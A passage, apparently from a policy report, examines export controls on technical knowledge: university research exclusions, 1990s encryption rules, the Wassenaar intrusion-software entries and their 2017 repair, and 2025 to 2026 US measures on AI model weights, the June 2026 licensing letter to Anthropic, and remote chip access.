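The rules also affect which projects a university will accept. The University of Rochester's *Export Controls Information* says that university policy forbids agreeing to restrict who may take part in a project, partly because doing so can jeopardize the exclusion. If a sponsor insists on such a clause, the university must consider whether the project can go ahead. This policy keeps laboratories open to foreign students, but it may push sensitive work to companies or to institutions willing to restrict access. The stakes are large in engineering. According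 to Mackie's slides, the Defense Department directly or indirectly funded 76% of university research in electrical engineering and 41% in computer science in 2008. No figures here show how many students lost a place on a project, or how much useful knowledge stayed out of foreign weapons programs, so the evidence can't settle whether the rules do more good than harm.

### The EU and the UK

The European Union and the United Kingdom also control intangible transfers of listed technology, but neither has a general deemed export rule. A professor in Berlin can normally show controlled dual-use data to an Indian student in the same laboratory without an export license, but would need one to email the data to the student in India. There are exceptions for weapons-related uses. For example, the EU can require authorization for technical assistance to a visitor from outside the bloc. Britain also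 vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive.

The European and British lists exempt "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim. The American exclusion depends more on whether researchers are free to publish. An open engineering project to improve a drone's wing could therefore qualify in the United States but fail the European test until its results were public. The American approach is looser in that it can cover applied work, but the European one lets colleagues share a laboratory more freely.

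### Is the knowledge public, or meant to be?

Published information is largely outside both American rulebooks, but they recognize different ways of making it public.

| Route | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | At accredited US institutions of higher learning | Anywhere the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so, including companies |
| Open conference | If held in the United States | No limit on location |
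| Posting on a public website | Not listed by name; public release in any form qualifies after government approval | Counts as publication |
| Sending a manuscript to journal reviewers | Not listed | Counts as publication if the author means it to become public |

Some items remain subject to the EAR even after they are published. One example is certain encryption software, and controls on it led to court battles over code as speech. Another is certain files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. For these files, officials considered what someone could do with them, not only whether they were secret.

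Roth and Sherman had already published a paper on how plasma devices affect airflow, and Roth could have taught its contents to any student. But the weekly reports contained new measurements made under a contract that restricted access. Roth confused the general science with the project's results when he claimed that the subject was in the public domain.

The draft that Dai emailed to China is a harder case. Roth apparently meant to publish it, but he could not make the data public by putting it in a paper, because the project's restrictions still applied. An interpretability researcher who plans to publish a new method, and has accepted no such restrictions, would be in a much stronger position even before the paper appeared. A company that kept the same method secret would lose the exclusion, though it would need a license only if some other control applied. Whether the exclusion covers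 research knowledge therefore depends on whether the knowledge is already public and, if not, whether the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so.

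## Controls on encryption and intrusion software

Roth shared the results of one contract with a handful of people, but a program can reach thousands in a day, and each of them can pass on a perfect copy. Governments faced this problem with encryption in the 1990s, and again two decades later with the tools behind spyware.

### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The same program can protect a bank's customers or hide a foreign army's orders from American eavesdroppers. Until 1996, the State Department kept most strong encryption software on the US Munitions List. Companies could easily export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits long, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley took three and a half hours to break a test message encrypted with a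 40-bit key, using about 250 workstations.

Exporters could measure key length in advance, and longer keys made messages harder for American agencies to read. But longer keys also protected every legitimate user, so the limit on key length left foreign customers with weak products. A commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites the judgment that the controls made "innocent Internet users abroad less secure" and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they worked.

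The controls also failed to keep strong encryption in the country. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. His supporters printed the source code in books, which people could export freely. Volunteers in Europe scanned one edition and rebuilt the program from it.

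Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code is speech and that the government can't require a license for speech. A district judge agreed, and so did two of three appeals judges in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate ruling. In a similar case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the encryption rules violated it.

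President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in late 1996. In January 2000, the department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review, and lifted most restrictions on published source code. Makers must still submit certain products for classification or report on them, and sales of more sensitive products to some foreign governments need a license. Authors of published code that uses non-standard cryptography must also notify the government.

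### The spyware entries of 2013

After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments accused of serious human rights violations. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) traces the later controls to these reports. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added several entries to their control list based on a new term, "intrusion software".

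Software counts as intrusion software only if it was specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program follows instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy-protection software.

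A commercial spyware product typically has two components. The intrusion software runs on the target's phone, and the customer, often a police or intelligence agency, uses the other component to create and direct it. The members controlled the customer's component and the knowledge needed to make either one, but left the intrusion software itself off the list. As a result, travelers whose phones are infected don't export a controlled item when they cross a border, and antivirus companies can send each other samples.

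The table gives the American numbers for these entries and shows how members changed the wording in 2017.

| Entry | What it covers | 2013 wording | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
| 4D004 | Software | Same as 4A005 | Same as 4A005, plus an exemption for ordinary software updates |
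| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using the items above | No exemption for defenders | Exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response |
| 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | No exemption for defenders | Same exemption as 4E001.a |

The last entry caused the most trouble. Russia had made a similar distinction when it delivered finished rocket engines to India without the production methods. A rocket engine is useful to a buyer who doesn't know how to make one, but a company needs to understand a flaw in its product to fix it.

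### How a vulnerability report became an export

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a security flaw in a router made by a German company. She writes a report that describes the flaw, includes a short program proving that it is serious, and explains how the program works. The program may meet the definition of intrusion software, which is not itself on the list, but her explanation may count as technology for developing intrusion software. Under the 2013 wording, she might therefore have needed a license to send the explanation to Germany, but not the program.

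The usual limits on technology controls would not have helped her much. Her report would probably meet the "required" test, because it explains how to get past a device's protections, which is the controlled performance of intrusion software.

The exemption for published information also works badly for software flaws. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix, so the report is still unpublished when the manufacturer needs it. A researcher who found a flaw in a router could have avoided the control by posting her report online at once, but she would have exposed everyone who owned the router. The research exclusion might have covered results she meant to publish, but security companies often share their findings only with a client or manufacturer.

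Some lawyers and security specialists saw the problem early. Just Security, a law and policy site, warned that the new language did not clearly separate spyware such as FinFisher from vulnerability information or programs that install updates automatically.

### The 2015 proposal and the 2017 repair

The EU added the entries to its own list in 2014. The United States asked for comments first, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. By default, officials would have denied licenses for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities" (the ability to hide deep in a system or to use a flaw that the system's maker doesn't yet know about). They could also have asked applicants for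 source code.

The proposal explicitly stated that the technology entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". It also covered products for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own network and find weak points.

Many of the almost 300 comments objected that the entries were too broad, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the technology control could cripple security research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other vendors thought the definition covered ordinary products that protect computers by modifying the code of other programs. These companies had a commercial interest in weaker rules. But Privacy International, which campaigns against the surveillance trade, also found the protections for research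 inadequate in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*.

The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal and chose to renegotiate the Wassenaar text with the other members in 2016 and 2017, although it could have written exemptions into American rules alone. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who took part, wrote in The Hill that the group wanted to avoid disrupting "internet defenses". Meanwhile, European exporters worked under the original wording for about three years. That period would be a good test of the objectors' fears, but no count of delayed or abandoned European research is known.

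In December 2017, the members published three changes. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control" so that the entries would focus on tools for directing an intrusion. They exempted software that only provides updates authorized by the system's owner or administrator, as long as the updated software is not intrusion software or a tool for delivering it. They also added a note to the technology entries. Under the American version of the note, the controls "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'."

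Under this exemption, vulnerability disclosure means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with," the "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with individuals or organizations that have the same responsibility, so that they can deal with the incident.

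The exemption therefore depends on the recipient and the purpose, not on the content. The researcher in Texas can now send her full report to the German manufacturer without a license. If she sends the same report to a friend in Germany who collects such flaws, the exemption doesn't apply. A second note preserves governments' right to check that exporters are using the exemption properly.

*Virus Bulletin*, a security publication, welcomed the fix in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). Its editor had worried that the 2013 wording would hinder people who share the tools used to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers) in order to shut those botnets down. But the note exempts only technology. A captured control tool is software, so it could still fall under 4D004.

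### The American license exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) added the revised entries to US rules. They took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The rule also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies export the listed items to most destinations without applying for a license. The exception covers hardware and software as well as technology, so it fills much of the gap that the Wassenaar note left.

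An exporter who wants to use the exception has to check four things:

1. The destination must not be one of a few embargoed countries, such as Iran or North Korea.
2. If the recipient is a government body, its country must not be on any of several American lists of countries that raise security or weapons concerns. There are narrow allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
3. If the recipient is a private party in a country on the stricter of those lists, such as China or Russia, it must be a favored user or be receiving the item for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Favored users are subsidiaries of American companies, banks, insurers and medical institutions.
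4. The exporter must not know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) show that the need for a license can depend on who is present. An American can train the security staff of a private Chinese partner company under the exception, but may need a license to release the same material if Chinese officials or their consultants join the session. The Wassenaar note still exempts technology shared with any country's government team responsible for fixing a flaw, but giving that team a controlled tool generally requires a license.

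According to the FAQs, running a penetration test on a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export, but downloading the testing program onto the client's network could be one. Unlike ITAR, which controls defense services, the EAR do not control services as such, so hacking for a foreign customer needs a license under these rules only if it involves exporting a controlled item or controlled technical data.

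Many testing products encrypt their own traffic, and these stay under the older encryption entries. An exporter could therefore have added encryption to an intrusion tool and sent it under the encryption exception, which, unlike ACE, had no ban on unauthorized use. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole in its final rule of May 2022.

Officials predicted that the rule would add 170 license applications a year, each taking just under half an hour, for a total of 84 hours valued at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered another figure. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in applications. It omits the harder work of deciding whether an item is controlled and whether a recipient works for a government, and any cooperation that researchers give up because they're unsure of the answers.

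### Did the controls limit spyware?

Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware and related surveillance tools, about half of them in Europe. They think export controls have produced significant results. When a company applies for a license, officials learn what it is selling and to whom, and they can refuse the license or attach conditions. Prosecutors can charge a company with exporting without a license, which is much easier to prove than its share of responsibility for how a foreign police force used the product.

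Governments have used these powers. In 2016, Italy revoked the broad export authorization of Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, which then had to apply for licenses one by one. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a license. But both actions came late. Leaked emails had exposed Hacking Team's customers the year before Italy acted, and the FinFisher companies were already insolvent when prosecutors brought charges.

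Licensing also lets a government approve sales it wants. Israel applies the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list without being a member, and its Defense Ministry licensed NSO Group's exports of the Pegasus spyware, including sales to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Tech Policy Press reports that ten resellers helped NSO sell Pegasus. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told the outlet that such intermediaries expand spyware sales despite export controls.

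The control list also has gaps. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) cites reports that companies exported tools for extracting data from phones without a license because the tools fell short of the listed technical standards. The EU created a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance tools in 2021, but no member state is reported to have used it. Britain has had more success with its catch-all for military, police and intelligence users in embargoed countries. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that it had stopped or brought under licensing several types of surveillance technology. States also disagree about whether letting a customer use controlled software online, without downloading it, counts as an export.

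Public records are still limited. The EU began publishing more detailed figures on surveillance licenses in January 2025, but only 14 member states supplied data for 2022 and 2023, and the figures don't show which state approved sales to which country. Switzerland and the United Kingdom publish more information.

The evidence suggests that licensing gave some governments information and leverage they would otherwise have lacked, and that they occasionally used them against a vendor. The evidence does not show that abusive governments ended up with less spyware. An analyst would need sales figures from before and after 2013 to measure that, but vendors and their customers keep those figures secret.

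### Does the definition catch the defenders?

The 2017 repair works best when someone reports a particular flaw to the people who can fix it. Much defensive work happens earlier, when researchers compare methods or build tools to look for undiscovered flaws. Commenters on the American rule asked for an exemption for this routine sharing. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused, saying that most of what they described, such as warnings about attackers' tactics, was never controlled. That is probably true of general warnings, but less so of detailed explanations of how to exploit a flaw, which researchers also exchange.

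Another commenter worried that researchers would have to check whether a foreign colleague works for a government before discussing a flaw. The bureau accepted that this would sometimes happen but kept the requirement. A large company can pay lawyers to do these checks, while an independent researcher may stop talking to people abroad.

The scope of the entries is still uncertain in 2026. Companies told Bromley and Brockmann that they still don't know how the entries apply when a company finds flaws and writes programs to test a client's defenses without reporting anything to a manufacturer. Governments also disagree about whether the entries cover exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The American FAQs exclude them, while some other governments have indicated that they are covered.

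The drafters learned of the original mistake largely because the Commerce Department published its plan and asked for comments. Defenders have no chance to comment when the department gives an order directly to one company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the department did this in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get licenses before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

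A control on interpretability tools could repeat the mistake of the 2013 controls on intrusion software by covering defensive work. Even a narrow-sounding entry, such as one for software "specially designed to defeat a model's safeguards", could cover safety teams, which need the same software to test those safeguards before release. A team's report on a weakness would also explain how to get past the safeguards. Before adopting such an entry, officials would need to go through a typical week of a safety team's work and check whether the definition covers any of it.

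## Export controls on AI models, 2025 to 2026

Most people who use an advanced AI model never receive a copy of it, as they would if they bought an encryption program or a spyware console, because the model runs on computers its developer controls and users receive only its answers. The US government has tried to control both the model and its use over the internet. In January 2025 it put model weights on a control list, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign users from accessing two of its models. It has since withdrawn both measures, but the dispute they caused over what counts as exporting a model continues.

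### A list entry for model weights

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule dealt with the chips that developers use to train AI. It also added an entry for model weights to the American control list, under the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the agency chose to control model weights. A model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. A thief can instantly copy them anywhere, so one leak could be permanent.

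The entry covered the weights of any model whose developer had used at least $10^{26}$ mathematical operations to train it. The count included later fine-tuning but not the work of collecting data. A technical note shows how to estimate the total. In a simple network with $N$ weights, running one training example through the model takes about $2N$ operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another $4N$. Training on $D$ examples therefore takes

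$$C = 6ND$$

For a language model, an example is roughly one word or piece of a word. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion examples takes $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with a trillion weights on the same data takes $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, so its weights would have required a license.

Developers can calculate this number in advance, as they can the range and payload of a rocket, because they set a computing budget before training starts. They would therefore know early whether the entry applied. But the bureau called computation only a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures.

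The drafters did close one way around the threshold, a technique called distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers and gets much of its ability with far less computation. Under the entry, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. Suppose a company spends $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations training a small model, mostly on answers from a secret model that took $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. The total is at least $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, so the small model's weights need a license. The MTCR has a similar safeguard, since officials must consider how far a rocket would fly with a lighter payload than the seller advertises.

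The license requirement applied worldwide. Applications faced a presumption of denial, as applications to export Category I missiles do, unless the destination was one of 18 partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could store weights in most other countries without a license if they met security conditions. They could also let foreign employees work with the weights, which the deemed export rule would otherwise have restricted. The entry also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad using chips subject to American export rules.

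Ordinary customers abroad could still use the most advanced models through apps and programming interfaces, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". The bureau presented this as an advantage of controlling weights, because people everywhere could benefit from a model while its weights stayed in secure places.

### Open weights and a moving threshold

The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published. The EAR generally exclude published technology, but the bureau also gave practical reasons. It knew of no open model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, considered the best closed models more capable, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It listed the work of small, independent groups that study model safety among those benefits. Interpretability researchers outside the large companies depend heavily on open weights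 because they can't record a model's activations without them.

People could also retrain an open model without bringing it under the control, up to a limit. The additional training could not exceed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25% of the computation needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as $2 \times 10^{25}$.)

A closed model's weights also required no license if the model had been trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open model. The bureau reasoned that someone planning an attack would have no reason to steal weights weaker than those they could download. The control could therefore loosen whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a stronger model. For drones, officials had to notice that consumer products had caught up with the thresholds and then rewrite the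 rules. Under 4E091, part of that adjustment was automatic, but the Commerce and Energy Departments still had to compare the models.

### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies.

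The announcement left the text of the regulations unchanged, so the entry stayed on the control list, unenforced, for another year and a half. On November 19, 2026, the department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions the new rule removes, though some of the older rule's chip provisions remain.

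The department never enforced the entry, so there is no record of how companies would have counted operations, how many licenses officials would have granted, or whether the control would have kept any model weights from a foreign military.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, people abroad could use them without anyone needing an export license. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on releasing advanced models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department was much stricter with Anthropic.

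Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's account, cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, a group the AI Diffusion Rule had exempted.

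Anthropic responded that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the letter did not apply. The letter covered a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio as well as a Canadian in Toronto. A company can use internet addresses to estimate its users' locations, but not to determine their citizenship.

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. On June 26, Lutnick signed a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On June 30, the department lifted the license requirement, 18 days after imposing it.

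Also on June 26, another developer announced that it would first release its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The developer called this a "short-term step". The government had instead used a license requirement on a different company.

The department said it was concerned that the models might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave this concern some factual basis. Anthropic objected that the reported weaknesses in its safeguards were minor and common to other companies' models. If so, the order would have done little to keep these abilities from foreign users, who could have used a competitor's model. The public record doesn't show which side was right about how serious the weaknesses were.

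Just Security also found it unclear why the department had acted against Anthropic alone. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting it. The timing fits that suspicion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that officials had received a warning only about Anthropic's models.

The department has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and has sometimes followed them with public rules. Such letters usually concern a few suspicious customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it. Unlike the 2015 proposal on intrusion software, it came with no chance to comment, and Anthropic's customers learned of it when the models stopped working.

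### Did the department have the authority?

According to Mayer Brown, the department relied on two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the EAR allows it to require a license when an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users, or serving military-intelligence purposes, in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela.

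The military-intelligence section fits the order poorly because it concerns a limited set of countries, while the letter covered every foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the dispute, adds that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The department could reply that only a worldwide control would work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian programmer online. Officials made a similar argument in the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for every destination because thieves might steal weights from any of them. The argument is weaker for online access than for weights, since a company can close a suspicious account at any time but nobody can take back stolen weights.

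Mayer Brown also questions whether the models count as "technology". In export law, technology has to relate to some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The firm says this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before companies sold access to systems like Claude. The letter covered the models as a whole, not just answers that might contain controlled information.

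The department could not easily have used the control list instead. The entry for model weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations in June 2026, but the department had announced its rescission in May 2025, so the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as already gone. Even if the department had revived the entry, it would have covered only transfers of the weights, which Anthropic's customers didn't receive.

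### Is using a model a release?

Even if the models were controlled technology, the order depended on treating a prompt and its answer as an export. When a user in Toronto prompts a model in an American data center, the weights stay there and only the answer crosses the border. Nothing needs to leave the country if the prompt comes from a foreign user in Ohio, and the department must show that Anthropic has "released" the technology to that person.

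The department's past statements favor Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a release has to reveal the technology. It said that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily enough, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. A Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code, and can read thousands of answers without learning how to reproduce the model by hand.

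In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau took the position that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export, as long as they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that the bureau still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. Although an agency can change its interpretation and an advisory opinion is not a law, companies can reasonably object if the agency abandons public guidance in a confidential letter.

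The Harvard Law Review essay also draws a comparison with object code, the machine-run form of a program. The deemed export rule excludes object code, although a skilled recipient may be able to reconstruct some of the source code from it. The recipient also has a complete working program, which is much more than a model's user gets. If that doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why answering a prompt should. However, the exclusion applies only inside the United States. Sending controlled object code abroad is still an export, so the comparison is a stronger argument for the user in Ohio than for the one in Toronto.

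According to the essay, the department will probably cite distillation in response. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the original model's answers, access gives it something close to a copy. The copy doesn't contain the original weights, but a foreign army would care more about what it can do. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this risk, because it has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted its models' abilities through distillation.

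Distillation is a good reason to restrict some access, but it doesn't justify an order as broad as this one. Distilling a model takes far more answers than an ordinary customer would request, but the letter required a license from the first prompt. A limit on how many answers each customer could collect would have addressed the problem more directly. The AI Diffusion Rule had dealt with distillation through its threshold for the distilled model's weights, and left use of the larger model unrestricted.

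Anthropic might also have argued that its models were exempt because the EAR do not cover published software. This argument could serve as a fallback to the claim that users never receive the model, though it seems to contradict that claim. If opening a model to the public releases its technology to every foreign user, then the public has the technology, and the department would struggle to explain why it remains controlled. A weakness of this defense is that publication under the EAR means people are free to pass on what is published, and no user of Fable 5 had a copy to pass on.

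### A lawsuit and a bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada, had been using Fable 5. It sued the government on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act.

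That choice of argument probably reflects the act, which exempts export control decisions from the usual requirement to consult the public and from much of the ordinary court review. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably.

Legion also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials". Congress has protected such materials, which include books and films, from the president's emergency sanctions powers. The protection doesn't directly limit the department's order, because the two come from different laws. It would matter more if the government tried to achieve the same result through sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia.

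No ruling in the case is known. The department lifted the license requirement a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to change. Courts usually dismiss a case when nothing remains to be decided, though they sometimes proceed with it if the government could easily repeat its conduct. The dispute over access may therefore stay unsettled until the department sends another such letter.

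Congress could settle the question sooner by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorize the Bureau of Industry and Security to regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending at the end of June. It is not known to have become law since. The firm takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this authority today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law only to remove doubt about it.

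Mayer Brown also suggests a more conventional course for the department. Once it knows which technical properties of a model concern it, it could publish them in the control list's temporary category for newly identified technologies. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a license, which they would not know from a letter to one company.

### Remote computing under the November 2026 rule

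The rule that removed 4E091 also deals with remote use, but of chips instead of models. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls this way. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

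The department attached the control to the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which online stores and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

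According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 of these chips. If they ran at 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, the time they would need to perform $10^{26}$ operations is

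$$\frac{10^{26}}{760 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or more than ten years. A company that stays below the threshold thus can't realistically train a model of the size that 4E091 covered. It could still run existing models or fine-tune smaller ones.

To keep companies from splitting up the work, the bureau also counts data centers together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A company could still rent a permitted amount from each of several unconnected data centers. That would be of little use for a single large training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could help a company serve many users or generate training data.

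The control still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts supplying a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license, even though the chips have not moved. This requirement has some precedent, because the EAR already treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a kind of transfer. Data centers that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

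The rule also requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

These measures have a firmer legal basis than the letter to Anthropic, since nobody disputes that shipping a chip is an export. They are also more practical, because a data center operator can measure how much computing power a customer uses and ask who owns the customer, while an AI company may have millions of users whose citizenship it doesn't know. The AI Diffusion Rule had similarly made certain chip buyers promise not to rent out enough computing power for companies from outside the partner countries to train a 4E091 model.

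### Transferred, or used at a distance?

The three American measures differ in which transactions they restrict.

| Transaction | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced) | Letter to Anthropic (June 12, 2026) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a model's weights abroad | License above $10^{26}$ operations, with exceptions | License for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No control; removes 4E091 |
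| Letting a foreign employee in the United States work with the weights | Exempt at companies based in the United States or a partner country | License | No control |
| Answering a foreign user's prompts | No new restriction | License | No control |
| Renting chips abroad to a Chinese company | Restricted through conditions on chip exports | Not covered | License above the computing threshold |

Rocketry has long had a similar distinction. A company that pays for a launch gets its satellite into orbit but never owns the rocket and can't take it apart, whereas India took possession of its Russian engines.

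Someone who downloads a model's weights is in India's position, or a better one, because weights can be copied and used any number of times. The developer can't see or stop what the new owner does with them, so any license has to come before the transfer. Someone who only sends prompts needs the developer's permission each time. The developer can keep records, refuse requests and close the account, so officials have less reason to decide everything in advance.

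Remote use can still do harm, since one answer may be enough to help an attacker and many may be enough to train a copy of the model. But it calls for different controls, and the EAR's authority over it is doubtful. Before deciding whether to license any AI tool, officials would need to ask whether the foreign user receives the tool itself or only uses it remotely.

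## Published interpretability methods: could they be listed?

Anyone who reads a paper describing an interpretability method has the method itself, not just remote access to a tool, and can apply it to an open-weight model they download. A government that wanted to control such methods would have to act before publication, when their uses are hardest to predict.

Researchers don't treat interpretability as purely defensive. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, name capability gains and dual use among the risks of work they recommend for safety. Others make capability a goal. Huang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, organize a survey around gains in "Alignment, Capability, and Efficiency", and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) mentions better performance alongside improved safety as a worthwhile aim. But aims are weak evidence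 that the methods are dangerous, so it matters what the methods have achieved.

### From induction heads to new architectures

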